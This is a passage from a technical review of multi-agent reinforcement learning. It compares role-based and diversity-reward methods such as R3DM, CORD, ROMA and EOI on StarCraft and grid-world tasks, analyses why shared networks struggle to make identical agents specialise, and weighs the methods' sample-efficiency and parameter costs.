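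A more awkward problem is that the published algorithm computes the role directly from the history, so strictly speaking the role adds no information about the future once the history and the encoder are known. R3DM gets around this by comparing what an agent would do in its own role with what it would do, after the same history, in each of its teammates' roles. This comparison is close to the test that would show whether ROMA's decoder ignores its input, except that R3DM rewards agents for passing it.

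### Paying for the role's effects

As in CDS, the reward has one part for actions and one for observations. The action part is again a KL divergence, but it compares the agent's action probabilities with their average over all the team's roles.

Suppose three units have the same history. Two have an attacking role and shoot with probability 0.9, otherwise retreating. The third has a luring role and shoots with probability 0.1. The average probability of shooting is 0.63, so each attacker's divergence from this average is 0.19 and the lurer's is 0.62. If all three units had the same action probabilities, every divergence would be 0, however different their role embeddings were.

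For observations, R3DM trains two models on stored experience to predict what an agent will observe next. Both use the world model of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that plans with learned predictions. One model receives the role and the other doesn't. If knowing the role makes the next observation easier to predict, the agent earns more. With one step of prediction and the settings used in the experiments, agent $i$'s reward is

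$$r_i=\beta_3D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(Q(\cdot\mid\tau_i,z_i))\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\tau_i)\big)+\beta_1\log q(o_i'\mid\tau_i,a_i,z_i)-\log p(o_i'\mid\tau_i,a_i),$$

where $q$ is the model that knows the role. R3DM adds up these rewards over all agents, multiplies the sum by a weight $\alpha$ of 0.05 or 0.1, and adds the result to the team reward.

This reward is nearly the same as the one in CDS, but it uses the role in place of the agent's identity. The change matters when several agents should do the same job. CDS rewards each agent for differing from the whole team, whereas R3DM rewards differences between roles. Its contrastive loss also keeps the roles within a group similar, so the two attackers can go on behaving alike.

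When $\beta_1$ is below 1, R3DM's reward also includes the curiosity term from CDS. Goel and colleagues set $\beta_1$ below 1 on five of the six SMACv2 maps. They set it to 0.2 on the two maps with Zerg units, which gives the curiosity term four times the weight of the role-dependent term. R3DM's results on those maps therefore can't be credited to role-specific behaviour alone.

### Results on StarCraft

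Goel and colleagues tested R3DM on six hard and super hard SMAC maps and six SMACv2 maps, with five random seeds. They compared it with QMIX, ACORM, CDS, GoMARL (which learns to group agents), CIA (which learns contrastive roles from each agent's contribution to the team) and EMC (which rewards exploration). They did not compare it with ROMA, EOI or HyperMARL.

On SMAC, R3DM learned faster and reached higher win rates on three super hard maps, including corridor. Goel and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in final win rate. As with CDS, the size of the lead depends on how well the baselines are tuned, since a carefully tuned QMIX has won every battle on corridor. R3DM also has some tuning, because its reward weights differ from map to map.

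The advantage was smaller on SMACv2. In five-against-five battles, R3DM won about as often as ACORM with Protoss and Terran units and more often with Zerg units. When ten agents faced eleven enemies, every method had a low win rate, including R3DM, which did better than the others with Protoss and Zerg units. Goel and colleagues call R3DM's gain in learning speed there marginal, but they also name the Protoss map as an example of the 20% improvement.

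Two battles on the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots, illustrate the reward's intended effect. At the first step, the role embeddings formed clearly separate groups in both ACORM and R3DM. By step 20, all of ACORM's agents were attacking together, and they lost. In the R3DM team, one Stalker had lured three Zealots away while the others split into two groups and defeated the weakened enemy. ACORM's agents had distinct role embeddings but did not divide the labour usefully, which the reward is meant to prevent. However, these are single episodes chosen to illustrate the method.

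### Removing one ingredient at a time

The same map was the setting for the closest available test of the two ingredients, because all the versions share one code base:

| Version | Contrastive loss | Diversity reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3DM | Yes | Yes | Best |
| R3DM without contrastive learning | No | Yes | Second |
| ACORM | Yes | No | Third |

On this map, adding the reward helped more than organising the roles, and doing both worked best. The comparison is cleaner than it would have been on most SMACv2 maps because $\beta_1$ was 1, which made the curiosity part of the reward zero.

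However, the version without contrastive learning still computed a role embedding from the agent's history and gave it to the policy. It lacked only the loss that groups the embeddings. The test therefore doesn't compare rewards with roles, and it can't show whether a plain agent ID would have worked as well as the embedding. No version removed both ingredients. R3DM also did particularly well on the map used for the test, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

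*Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) also raises doubts about ACORM's contrastive learning. It reports that ACORM's performance collapsed on nearly all SMAC maps without repeated clustering of the agents. Yet in tests by Hu and colleagues, ACORM could still beat QMIX on some maps without any contrastive learning. Contrastive learning with outdated clusters may be worse than none, because the loss would keep pulling together the roles of agents whose jobs have since diverged.

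Goel and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the models predict. One and two steps gave statistically similar results, five did worse, and ten did worst. They suspect that prediction errors build up because each model uses only one agent's history. The main experiments therefore use a single step. This means R3DM rewards a role's effect on the next action and observation, although the paper presents it as linking roles to future trajectories. Any longer-term effect has to come from ordinary value learning.

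Final win rates were statistically indistinguishable with two to eight groups, but agents learned fastest with three. With eight groups, each of the eight agents can end up in its own group, and its role then becomes more like an individual identity. Agents with similar jobs would then share less of what they learn, which may explain the slower start.

Goel and colleagues name two limits. Someone has to choose the number of roles in advance, and the prediction models ignore what other agents do. If a teammate kills an enemy, for example, an agent's view changes for reasons unrelated to its own role, and neither model can properly account for that change.

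### Rewarding the assignment of roles

*CORD* (Matsuyama, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies rewards earlier, when the system assigns roles. It was designed to train teams that can cope with new sizes and unfamiliar partners. A controller assigns the roles based on every agent's observations, and each agent then acts on its role and its own observation.

Matsuyama and colleagues start from the idea that a varied distribution of roles, one with high entropy, prepares a team for new situations. Random roles would have high entropy too, so they add the condition that an agent's role should depend on its teammates. In their example, hard rock slows down the excavators on a building site, and some of the transporters switch to clearing debris. With $c$ for the roles, $q$ for what the controller knows about each agent's own situation and $I$ for the influence of its teammates, the entropy splits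 into

$$H(c\mid q)=\mathrm{MI}(c;I\mid q)+H(c\mid I,q).$$

CORD turns each term into a reward:

- For $\mathrm{MI}(c;I\mid q)$, it compares the role distribution that the controller produces with the one it would produce if a constant replaced the information about teammates. The larger the KL divergence, the higher the reward.
- For $H(c\mid I,q)$, it builds a matrix with the entry $e^{-d_{ij}}$ for each pair of agents, where $d_{ij}$ measures how far apart their role distributions are. The reward is the determinant of this matrix. The link to entropy rests on the assumption that the roles are Gaussian with this matrix as their covariance.

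For two agents, the determinant is $1-e^{-2d}$, which is 0 if their role distributions are identical and 0.98 if $d=2$. In a larger team, the determinant is zero if any two agents have identical distributions, because the matrix has two equal rows. CORD therefore discourages agents from sharing a role, even when the task has more agents than jobs. R3DM is more tolerant of shared roles.

Neither of CORD's rewards is based on what agents do with their roles, so the task reward has to make the roles affect behaviour, as in ROMA.

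In the main ablation, agents gather resources and defend a home from invaders. They trained in teams of two to four. The tests used larger teams, made up either entirely of trained agents or partly of unfamiliar agents built into the environment. The table gives the average reward over five runs.

| Version | Training | 5 trained agents | 6 trained agents | 5 agents, some unfamiliar | 6 agents, some unfamiliar |
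|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORD | 138.5 | 183.4 | 210.5 | 139.2 | 166.3 |
| Learned roles, no added rewards | 115.5 | 176.1 | 202.1 | 93.0 | 113.0 |
| Random roles | 68.9 | 118.4 | 140.1 | 110.0 | 132.8 |

In larger teams, CORD's rewards raised the score by only about 4% with trained partners, which is within the variation between runs, but by almost half with unfamiliar partners. Without the rewards, learned roles did worse than random ones with unfamiliar partners, probably because the controller had adapted to the teammates it trained with. The rewards therefore seem to matter most when the team changes, a situation that R3DM's tests did not cover.

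In StarCraft, Matsuyama and colleagues trained on teams of three to seven units and found CORD best in 8 of 12 tests with new team sizes or partners. It did less well with all-Marine teams. With eight Marines, CORD won 66% of battles, while ALMA, set to use a single subtask, won 79%. Matsuyama and colleagues attribute this to more role diversity than the task requires, which fits the behaviour of the determinant. ROMA won only 4% to 6% of battles in the eight tests with new team sizes, but the comparison is uneven because ROMA's agents act on local observations, whereas CORD's controller needs information from the whole team even after training. CORD's designers acknowledge this as its main limitation.

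### Holding a role for a fixed time

R3DM recomputes each agent's role at every step, whereas *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has agents keep a role for a fixed number of steps. The task is a simulated air battle between two pairs of aircraft. An attention network first models how the aircraft and missiles relate to one another, and a high-level policy then chooses a role for each agent. Both agents share a low-level policy, which receives the agent's ID and an embedding of its role and selects a manoeuvre.

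DRG-MAPPO connects a role with future behaviour in another way, without a diversity reward. Its high-level policy treats roles as actions and learns to choose them from the reward that follows. Holding a role gives it time to have an effect. But if the two roles led to the same manoeuvres, neither would earn more reward and the policy would not learn to prefer either, so the task must still make the difference worthwhile.

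DRG-MAPPO reached a peak win rate of 87%, and it won 69.9% of battles on average when the trained methods played one another. In one episode, an aircraft in the supporting role flew ahead to draw fire while the leader attacked from the side. In the ablations, performance fluctuated severely when agents could change roles at any time, which supports having agents hold their roles.

It is hard to tell how much of the division of labour came from the roles. The agent ID alone could be enough to make two aircraft behave differently, and the designers added hand-designed rewards for pointing at a nearby enemy and avoiding missiles. They also trained the network to predict which enemy to attack, using a rule that favours targets already under fire from a teammate, so the agents' habit of attacking the same enemy comes partly from this training.

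Büchi and colleagues group R3DM with methods that change behaviour on a schedule instead of in response to events. A fixed period can end at the wrong moment. They also object that extra rewards cannot guarantee a team's final diversity. Their own method, like DiCo, holds diversity at a chosen level, and they prove that this removes from each update any part that would change the measured diversity. They conclude that diversity doesn't interfere with maximising the reward. But if the chosen level is wrong for the task, the removed part may be what the team needed to learn.

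### When the network receives a role label

R3DM's reward trains the network to use the role, but the network's structure may also affect whether it can. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, studied this with roles fixed by the designer. In a three-against-three StarCraft battle, a Marine, a Marauder and a Medivac each had a role label. Some versions used attention, which lets an agent weigh each teammate according to both agents' roles. Others used a flat network that takes all the information as one vector. The table gives the average win rate over five seeds.

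| Network | Role labels | Policies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes | One per role | 79.4% |
| Attention, without the layer relating units to one another | Yes | One per role | 65.6% |
| Attention | No | One shared | 65.4% |
| Flat | Yes | One per role | 48.0% |
| Flat | No | One per role | 46.4% |

Labels added only 1.6 points to the flat network, which is within the noise. This may be partly because each role had its own policy in the test, so the label for an agent's own role never changed and gave that policy no new information. A shared network might gain more from that label.

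With attention, removing the labels coincided with a drop of 14 points, but the version without labels also switched to one shared policy. Hong treats the 14 points as an upper limit on the effect of the labels, which is right only if sharing didn't help. The shared policy learned from three times as much data per parameter, which could have offset some of the harm from removing the labels, so their true effect could be larger than 14 points.

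Attention had a clearer effect, raising the win rate by 31.4 points over a flat network when both used labels and separate policies. Hong estimates that up to a third of this gap could be due to the flat network having to process empty slots for absent units. In larger battles, the gap shrank to within the variation between runs. The win rates were 38.0% with attention and 36.3% without it for six units a side, and 11.0% and 6.0% for nine.

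## Why similar first observations hold specialisation back

Jiang and Lu objected that ROMA gives similar roles to agents with similar first observations. Goel and colleagues rely on the same objection when they criticise earlier role methods with the example of two drones that fly to the same fire. The problem can also arise without a role encoder, whenever agents share a network and nothing in the network's input tells them apart.

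### Two drones and two fires

If both drones run the same policy $\pi_\theta$ and receive the same observation $o$, they get the same action probabilities, $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)$. Adding memory with a recurrent network doesn't help at first, because both drones start with the same memory, and their memories stay equal as long as the drones observe the same things and take the same actions.

Let $p$ be the probability that a drone flies to the left fire. Each drone draws its action independently, so the probability that they split up is

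$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)=\tfrac12-2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2\le\tfrac12.$$

Training cannot raise the chance that the drones split above one half. The chance falls as the policy favours one action more strongly, to 18% at $p=0.9$ and 2% at $p=0.99$. If the drones act greedily, always taking the action with the highest value or probability, they never split as long as equal actions lead to equal new observations.

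The limit is tighter for larger teams. Suppose four agents have to enter four different rooms, and each agent chooses room $k$ with probability $p_k$. There are $4!$ ways to assign the agents to the rooms, and each has probability $p_1p_2p_3p_4$. This product is largest when every $p_k$ is 1/4, so the agents succeed with probability at most

$$\frac{4!}{4^4}=\frac{24}{256}\approx 9\%.$$

With eight agents and eight rooms, the limit is 0.24%.

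Communication alone doesn't solve the drones' problem. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat agents as points in a graph, with a link between any two that exchange messages. They prove that if two agents share a network, have equal observations and occupy equivalent places in the graph, the network gives them equal outputs, however many rounds of messages they exchange. Two such drones send each other identical messages, so neither receives any information that could make it act differently from the other.

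### Interchangeable agents with different jobs

One might conclude that interchangeable agents have to behave alike. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, show why this doesn't follow by separating the symmetry of a task from the symmetry of a policy. They consider transformations $g$ that exchange agents and relabel states, actions and observations to match. For a joint policy $\pi$, let $V^\pi$ list the expected future reward of every agent at every time step, for every state and every combination of the agents' histories. The transformation is a symmetry of the task if

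$$V^{g\cdot\pi}=g\cdot V^{\pi}\quad\text{for every decentralised policy }\pi.$$

In other words, swapping the agents' policies and then evaluating them gives the same result as evaluating them first and then relabelling the values. Two agents have the same structural type if some symmetry of the task turns one into the other. The two drones have the same type because swapping them doesn't affect how well any plan works.

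A policy is symmetric only if exchanging the drones leaves it unchanged, so that $g\cdot\pi=\pi$. The plan "drone 1 left, drone 2 right" is not symmetric, because the exchange turns it into "drone 1 right, drone 2 left", which is a different but equally good plan. Parameter sharing, not the symmetry of the task, rules out both of these best plans, because a shared network without IDs can represent only symmetric policies.

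Wang and Lawry add that exploration noise can make a symmetric policy asymmetric if the noise treats the agents differently. Exploration noise usually has the same distribution for every agent. It can make the drones act differently in a particular episode, but it doesn't give either drone a lasting preference for one fire.

A shared reward doesn't make agents interchangeable either. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive whatever number agent 1 chose. The agents have different structural types because only agent 1's choice affects the reward. A shared network can still earn the maximum reward, since both agents can choose 1. The drones have the same type but need to behave differently. An agent's structural type therefore doesn't indicate whether the team needs a division of labour.

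### Roles from equal observations

ROMA samples each agent's role from a distribution that depends only on that agent's current observation, so when the two drones have the same observation, their roles differ only by sampling noise.

ROMA draws new noise at every step, so the noise can change a drone's behaviour from one moment to the next, but it doesn't assign the drone to a fire. With ROMA's three role dimensions and its minimum variance of 0.1, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the sampled roles of two drones with equal observations is $\sqrt{3\times 0.2}\approx0.77$ at a single step. If their observations stayed equal for 20 steps, the distance between their average roles would typically be only about 0.17.

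Different noise can still help indirectly if it leads the drones to take different actions, because they then end up in different places and observe different things. The encoder can then give them lasting differences in role. Ordinary exploration has the same effect. ROMA's agents eventually take a random action 5% of the time. Firefighters, the grid world in which Jiang and Lu tested ROMA, has six actions and 20 steps. With those numbers, two otherwise identical agents have about an 8% chance of acting differently at each step, and about an 82% chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps. Equal first observations would therefore usually only delay a difference between two agents during training.

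The objection also applies less to ROMA if its encoder receives an agent ID, because the agents then have different inputs from the first step and the encoder can learn to give them different roles. Wang and colleagues don't mention an ID in their description of the observation, and for StarCraft they say only that they used the benchmark's default observation settings. Jiang and Lu used ROMA's default settings and report that the firefighters started with the same observations, but they don't mention an ID in ROMA's input either, so it remains unclear whether the encoder receives one. Jiang and Lu also don't report a version of the test in which the firefighters start in different places, which would show how much of ROMA's slow learning was due to equal observations.

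R3DM has the same difficulty in its own example if the drones' observations are exactly equal. Equal histories give equal roles, so a drone would act the same in its own role as in its teammate's, and the reward for distinctive actions is zero. Once the prediction models have learned from such cases, the role can't help them predict the next observation either. R3DM's reward therefore can't separate the drones at first, but it can enlarge a difference once their observations differ slightly or they have taken different actions. In the published settings, the network receives the agent's last action, so a single random action is enough to make the histories differ.

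### How early success hides the other task

In Jiang and Lu's camera example, equal policies are part of the problem. Early success with the easy target also keeps the cameras from learning to catch the hard one.

Suppose each camera chases target 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise chases target 2. A camera that chases target 1 catches it 80% of the time. Target 2 is harder and the cameras have had little practice, so a camera that chases it succeeds only 5% of the time. The team earns 1 for each target that at least one camera catches, so its expected reward is

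$$J(p)=\big[1-(1-0.8p)^2\big]+\big[1-(1-0.05(1-p))^2\big].$$

At $p=0.5$ this is 0.69, and it rises steadily to 0.96 at $p=1$. Training therefore pushes both cameras towards target 1.

As $p$ rises, the cameras also get less practice with target 2. The team catches it about once in 20 episodes at $p=0.5$ but about once in 500 at $p=0.98$, which leaves very little successful experience to learn from. If the cameras had enough practice to catch target 2 as reliably as target 1, they could chase one target each and earn 1.6.

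Separate networks don't remove this trap. If camera 2 always chases target 1, camera 1 adds 0.16 to the expected reward by chasing it too, because camera 2 misses 20% of the time and camera 1 then succeeds 80% of the time. Camera 1 would add only 0.05 by trying target 2. This is consistent with Pac-Men, where most of Jiang and Lu's QMIX agents crowded into one room despite having separate networks.

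Parameter sharing becomes the main obstacle once the cameras are skilled at both tasks. Suppose each camera catches the target it chooses 80% of the time. The best shared policy is to choose at random, which earns the team 1.28 on average. With separate networks, if camera 2 slightly favours target 2, camera 1 gains by choosing target 1 more often, which in turn increases camera 2's gain from choosing target 2. This can continue until each camera has its own target and the team earns 1.6.

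### A diversity reward also needs a first difference

EOI's bonus enlarges existing differences between agents, so it too depends on how much they differ at the start. Jiang and Lu tested this with four QMIX agents that had separate networks, first initialising each network randomly. The agents already tended towards clearly different actions before training, and the researchers consider this the main reason EOI worked well without its two regularisers.

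They then started all four networks with the same weights. EOI's performance without the regularisers dropped considerably, but with both regularisers it hardly changed.

This test is easier than one with permanent parameter sharing, where all agents use the same parameters throughout training. Here the four networks start out identical, but they can diverge from the first update because QMIX's mixing network can weight each agent's value differently.

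If all agents observe the full state, the classifier can do no better than give each of the $n$ agents a probability of $1/n$. With four agents and $\alpha=0.2$, each agent would earn 0.05 per step whatever it did. Moving to another room wouldn't make an agent more recognisable, because its teammates would all observe the same change.

Jiang and Lu mention that the classifier could receive a summary of the agent's trajectory instead of a single observation. If the summary included the agent's own actions, the classifier could use them to tell apart agents with the same view. CDS already rewards distinctive actions after the same history, so the agents' observations don't have to differ. However, the agents can act on that reward only if they have an agent ID or private value functions.

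### Choosing different actions

The Specialisation game of Tessera and colleagues reduces the problem to its simplest form. It draws on a version of the XOR game, in which two agents have to choose different actions. In the two-player Specialisation game, each agent earns 1 if the actions differ and 0.5 if they match. Tessera and colleagues prove that a shared policy without IDs can't reach the best reward. If $\alpha$ is now the probability of the first action, the expected reward is

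$$0.5\alpha^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)+0.5(1-\alpha)^2=0.75-(\alpha-0.5)^2\le0.75.$$

With $n$ agents and $n$ actions, an agent that shares its action with $k-1$ others earns $1/k$. If all agents choose uniformly at random, the expected reward is $1-(1-1/n)^n$. The table lists this benchmark beside the rewards that Tessera and colleagues measured in the repeated game, where the agents see everyone's previous actions.

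| Agents | Shared | Shared with ID | Separate | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The shared network without IDs scored $1/n$ in every row, which is what a team earns if all its agents choose the same action. For two agents, this is 0.5, below the 0.75 that the proof allows. The scores also didn't vary between training runs, which suggests either that the agents acted greedily in the tests or that training had settled on a single action.

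The separate networks clearly beat the random-choice benchmark only with two agents, and with 16 they only matched it. Sixteen untrained networks that each favoured a random action would do about as well. In the larger games, much of the advantage of separate networks may therefore come from their different starting weights rather than from a learned division of labour.

The shared network with IDs did worse than random choice in every row, even though IDs make a perfect solution possible. In the one-shot version of the game, where agents have no previous actions to observe, the same kind of network stayed close to the best reward as the team grew. The ID therefore breaks the symmetry, but the network performs poorly when it also has to process an observation, which leads to the conflicting updates HyperMARL is designed to avoid.

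Agents could also do well in the repeated game without IDs if they remembered their own actions. Two agents could choose at random until their actions differed, then each repeat its own last action. The chance that they haven't yet differed by step $t$ is $2^{-t}$, so they would average about 0.95 per step over a ten-step episode. The original setup rules this out for a shared network without IDs, because the network's input lists the previous actions without marking which one was the agent's own.

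### Drones that have to spread out

Morris and colleagues tested several ways of breaking symmetry in a task called Drone Scatter. Four drones search a uniform, fenced field for a hidden target that they can detect only from close by. Each drone sees only the ground directly below it and its own last action. The drones share a network, exchange messages and earn extra reward for splitting up.

The researchers compared the plain network with two altered versions. One adds a unique ID to each drone's observation. The other adds random numbers, which make up 75% of the observation and change at every step. Either addition is enough in theory, because Morris and colleagues prove that some network can produce any desired set of actions for otherwise identical agents by using IDs or, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, random numbers.

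The table averages their results over five communication methods. Results are better when the drones are farther apart and reach the target in fewer steps. "Sampled" means the drones draw actions from the policy's probabilities, and "greedy" means they take the most probable action.

| Version | Distance, sampled | Distance, greedy | Steps, sampled | Steps, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.9 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 13.6 |
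| With noise | 9.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| With ID | 12.2 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

Drones that moved at random had an average distance of 5.8 and needed 17.4 steps.

IDs gave the best averages in every column. They let the network tie a direction to a particular drone from the first step, whether or not it samples actions.

The plain drones spread out further when they sampled their actions than when they chose greedily. Morris and colleagues attribute this to a combination of sampling, observation and memory. The drones start with the same action probabilities but may draw different actions, and each drone then observes its own last action and carries the difference forward in its recurrent network. Greedy choice removes the initial random difference. The greedy plain drones still did better than random movement, so they may not have stayed identical. Some may have reached the fence before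 others and observed something different.

Noise made almost no difference when the drones were already sampling actions, but it helped somewhat when they chose actions greedily. It probably doesn't help more because it changes at every step. The drones can use messages to compare their random numbers and agree, for example, that the one with the highest number flies north, but at the next step they all have new numbers and a different drone may have the highest. ROMA's role noise also changes at every step, and its agents have no messages for comparing it.

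Noise can also make other tasks harder to learn. In Predator-Prey, where agents have to catch prey, the communication method CommNet succeeded 88% of the time with nothing added to the observations and 91% with IDs. Its success rate fell to 48% when noise made up a quarter of the observation and to 19% when it made up three quarters. IDs were usually harmless in the standard tasks, although they lowered one method's success rate in a traffic junction task from 97% to 80%.

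### When first observations already differ

In StarCraft, units start in different positions and sometimes belong to different types, so their first observations differ. Wang and colleagues show that ROMA's trained encoder uses these differences at the first time step, when roles differ by unit type on MMM2 and by position on the maps with 10 and 27 Marines.

On the ten-Marine map, the encoder gradually learned to base the first roles on position, and the win rate rose as it did so. Different observations therefore give the encoder a basis for assigning different roles, but it still has to learn which differences matter.

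The Marines also show that interchangeable agents can have different observations. Ten identical Marines presumably have the same structural type, because you can swap any two of them along with their positions and health. But at any given moment they stand in different places, so a shared network can give them different jobs with a rule such as "the Marine on the left goes left".

Unit types may also explain why R3DM and ACORM had distinct groups of roles at the first step of the battle that Goel and colleagues analysed. Goel and colleagues give no reason for the grouping, but the team contained both Stalkers and Zealots.

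A shared policy can sometimes learn to specialise without any roles or diversity reward. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal, such as defeating all opponents, instead of a detailed reward. Each agent used outcomes the team had reached to learn which of its actions made later team outcomes more likely. The method won on four StarCraft maps where earlier methods never won, including one with eight Marines a side. The researchers report that the agents specialised and took on different roles. The method assumes that the agents are alike, and for teams whose agents differ, the researchers recommend adding each agent's index or type to its observation. The results don't isolate the effect of different starting positions, because the method also learns differently from the earlier ones.

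Jiang and Lu made one StarCraft map harder by shortening the agents' sight, simplifying their observations, making the reward sparse and reducing how far a unit moves in one step. On this map, seven Zealots have to spread out so that the explosions of 32 Banelings don't hit many of them at once. Ordinary QMIX had trouble finding any way to win, while EOI learned to solve the task. QMIX may have struggled partly because the Zealots looked more alike in the reduced observations, but the other changes may also have contributed.

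### Ways to tell agents apart

The remedies differ in how soon they can separate agents and in whether the difference lasts. The table applies them to two drones that receive the same observations and can't communicate.

| Remedy | Best chance of splitting at the first step | Does the difference last? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID in a shared network | 100% | Yes | Can be hard to learn alongside observations |
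| Separate networks | 100% | Yes | Each agent learns only from its own experience |
| New noise at every step | 50% | Only through its effects | Can slow learning |
| Noise drawn once per episode | 50% | For that episode | Doesn't coordinate the choices |
| Memory of sampled actions | 50% | Once the actions differ | Needs random choices and time |

Noise fixed for a whole episode would give each drone a consistent preference, but both drones might prefer the same fire. If they could exchange their random numbers, the drone with the higher number could always go left. The numbers would work as temporary IDs, which would also suit teams whose size changes. Morris and colleagues redrew the noise at every step, so their results don't show how well fixed noise would work.

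Memory is often enough for agents to specialise when they have time to correct a bad start. Two drones that each choose a direction at random at every step have only a 3% chance of matching five times in a row. Once their choices differ, each can remember its own direction and keep to it. Memory helps less if the first choice commits them to a fire, the time limit is short or they have to act greedily.

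A role encoder could also receive an agent ID as well as the agent's history. It could then give the drones different roles at the first step and still change them later. Training may be harder, as it was in Tessera and colleagues' test of a hypernetwork that received both inputs. ACORM and R3DM might avoid that problem because they don't generate weights from the role.

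## Which approach learns faster, and at what cost

Jiang and Lu found that ROMA needed more episodes of play to learn than QMIX with their diversity reward. This compares how much experience the agents have to collect, measured in environment steps. A full comparison would also include computing time, memory and tuning. Computing time is how long the hardware takes to simulate those steps and learn from them. Memory depends largely on how many parameters the system stores. Tuning is the extra training needed to find good settings, which learning curves leave out.

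A method that needs fewer environment steps but more computation per step saves training time only if the simulator is slow enough. Suppose method A needs 2 million steps and 1 millisecond of learning per step, while method B needs 1 million steps and 4 milliseconds of learning per step. If the simulator takes 1 millisecond per step, A finishes in 67 minutes and B in 83. If the simulator takes 10 milliseconds per step, A finishes in 6.1 hours and B in 3.9.

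| Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ROMA and EOI in Firefighters | Environment steps |
| Learning curves on StarCraft and football | Environment steps |
| HyperMARL's timing tests | Computing time and memory for choosing actions |
| Parameter counts | Part of the memory, and roughly the computing time |
| Published settings and searches | Tuning, usually only in part |

### Four firefighters and one water tank

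Firefighters is a grid world with two burning areas and two rivers. Four agents start in the same burning area. Each sees the 5 × 5 block of cells around it and can move in four directions, spray water or pump water. The agents share a tank that starts with four units of water. Spraying a burning cell puts out the fire and uses one unit, and pumping at a river adds one. After 20 steps, the team receives its only reward, the number of fires it has put out.

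A team that never pumps can score at most 4. For the team to score higher, an agent has to leave the fires and walk to a river to pump more water. This raises the score only if its teammates use up the original four units and then spray the new water too.

Agents trained with QMIX and MAAC put out the nearby fires until the tank was empty, and both methods settled at an average reward of 4. EOI with MAAC earned the most. Two of its agents went to pump water, and the other two fought fires in different areas.

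Jiang and Lu also tested two methods from outside the dispute over roles. EDTI rewards agents for exploring rarely visited states and for influencing their teammates' returns. It escaped the poor solution but levelled off below EOI. Jiang and Lu partly blame its heavy computation, although heavy computation would normally add hours to training, not episodes. The other method, HC, first teaches each agent a set of skills and then learns which skill to use. Learning the skills alone took 6,000 episodes, or 120,000 steps, and HC then had trouble finding good team policies.

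ROMA converged more slowly than EOI with QMIX. Jiang and Lu show this in learning curves averaged over five runs but don't quantify the difference. The comparison is fair in one respect, because both methods build on QMIX, but the two teams differed in more than whether they used roles or rewards.

EOI's agents had separate networks in all the grid worlds, whereas ROMA's agents share most of their parameters by design. Separate networks alone did not solve the task, since the plain QMIX agents also had them and stayed at 4. They may still have helped EOI, because its bonus needs some initial difference between agents to enlarge. But Wang and colleagues found that separate networks slowed QMIX down on StarCraft, so their net effect in Firefighters could be positive or negative.

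Jiang and Lu also ran ROMA with its default settings, which Wang and colleagues had chosen for StarCraft. If they kept all the defaults, the two methods learned under rather different conditions:

| Setting | EOI with QMIX | ROMA's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's network | Two hidden layers of 128 units | Recurrent layer of 64 units |
| Optimiser | Adam | RMSprop |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
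| Discount factor | 0.98 | 0.99 |

ROMA's two added losses also have fixed weights, chosen by a grid search on StarCraft. The best weights depend on the size of the ordinary task error, which can differ a lot between a StarCraft battle and a 20-step game with a single reward. Jiang and Lu used the same EOI bonus weight with QMIX in all three grid worlds, so they didn't tune it for Firefighters alone, but they did choose it for tasks of this kind.

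Finally, all four agents had the same first observation, which hinders a role encoder more than separate networks. Testing each method with shared and with separate networks, and with agents starting in one area and in several, could separate these explanations. Five runs of each of these eight versions would make 40 runs of a small grid world. Without them, the result is decent evidence that EOI was faster in this task, but weak evidence about why.

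### Is generating parameters inefficient?

Jiang and Lu's first explanation for the result is that ROMA has to generate varied parameters in a large parameter space. Readers can check the size of this space using the published layer sizes.

The output layer that ROMA generates has 65 parameters per action, so it has 390 in Firefighters, where agents have six actions. The decoder turns the three numbers of the role into these 390 parameters through a hidden layer of 12 units. It has

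$$\underbrace{(3+1)\times 12}_{48}+\underbrace{(12+1)\times 390}_{5{,}070}=5{,}118$$

learned parameters, which all agents share. Because everything passes through 12 hidden units, a change of role can move the 390 parameters in at most 12 independent directions.

EOI's agents had more parameters to train. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units has 16,512 parameters between those layers and 774 in an output layer for six actions, so four separate networks have more than 69,000, not counting their input layers. If the number of parameters determined how fast a team learns, EOI should have been the slower method.

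Generation could still be slow for other reasons. In ROMA, role noise and new observations keep changing the output layer, so the recurrent layer below it has to keep adapting to those changes. But this problem comes from what ROMA feeds into the decoder, so it would not affect a hypernetwork whose input stays fixed.

HyperMARL uses such a hypernetwork to generate the whole policy. Tessera and colleagues trained all methods for 20 million steps in Dispersion, and HyperMARL matched separate networks. On the simpler SMAX maps, some shared networks learned slightly faster at first, but HyperMARL caught up. Generating parameters therefore doesn't necessarily require many extra environment steps. The evidence is indirect, because Tessera and colleagues did not test EOI, and agents in Dispersion learned from individual rewards instead of a team reward.

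### Memory and running time

Generating a whole network takes far more memory than generating one layer. If each agent's policy has $m$ parameters, separate networks for $n$ agents have $nm$ learned parameters. A linear hypernetwork has one row of $m$ parameters per agent and one shared row, for a total of $(n+1)m$. If a hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 64 units, each generated parameter requires 64 weights and a bias, so the total is about $65m$ regardless of the number of agents.

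| Design | 4 agents | 30 agents | 100 agents | 1,024 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ |
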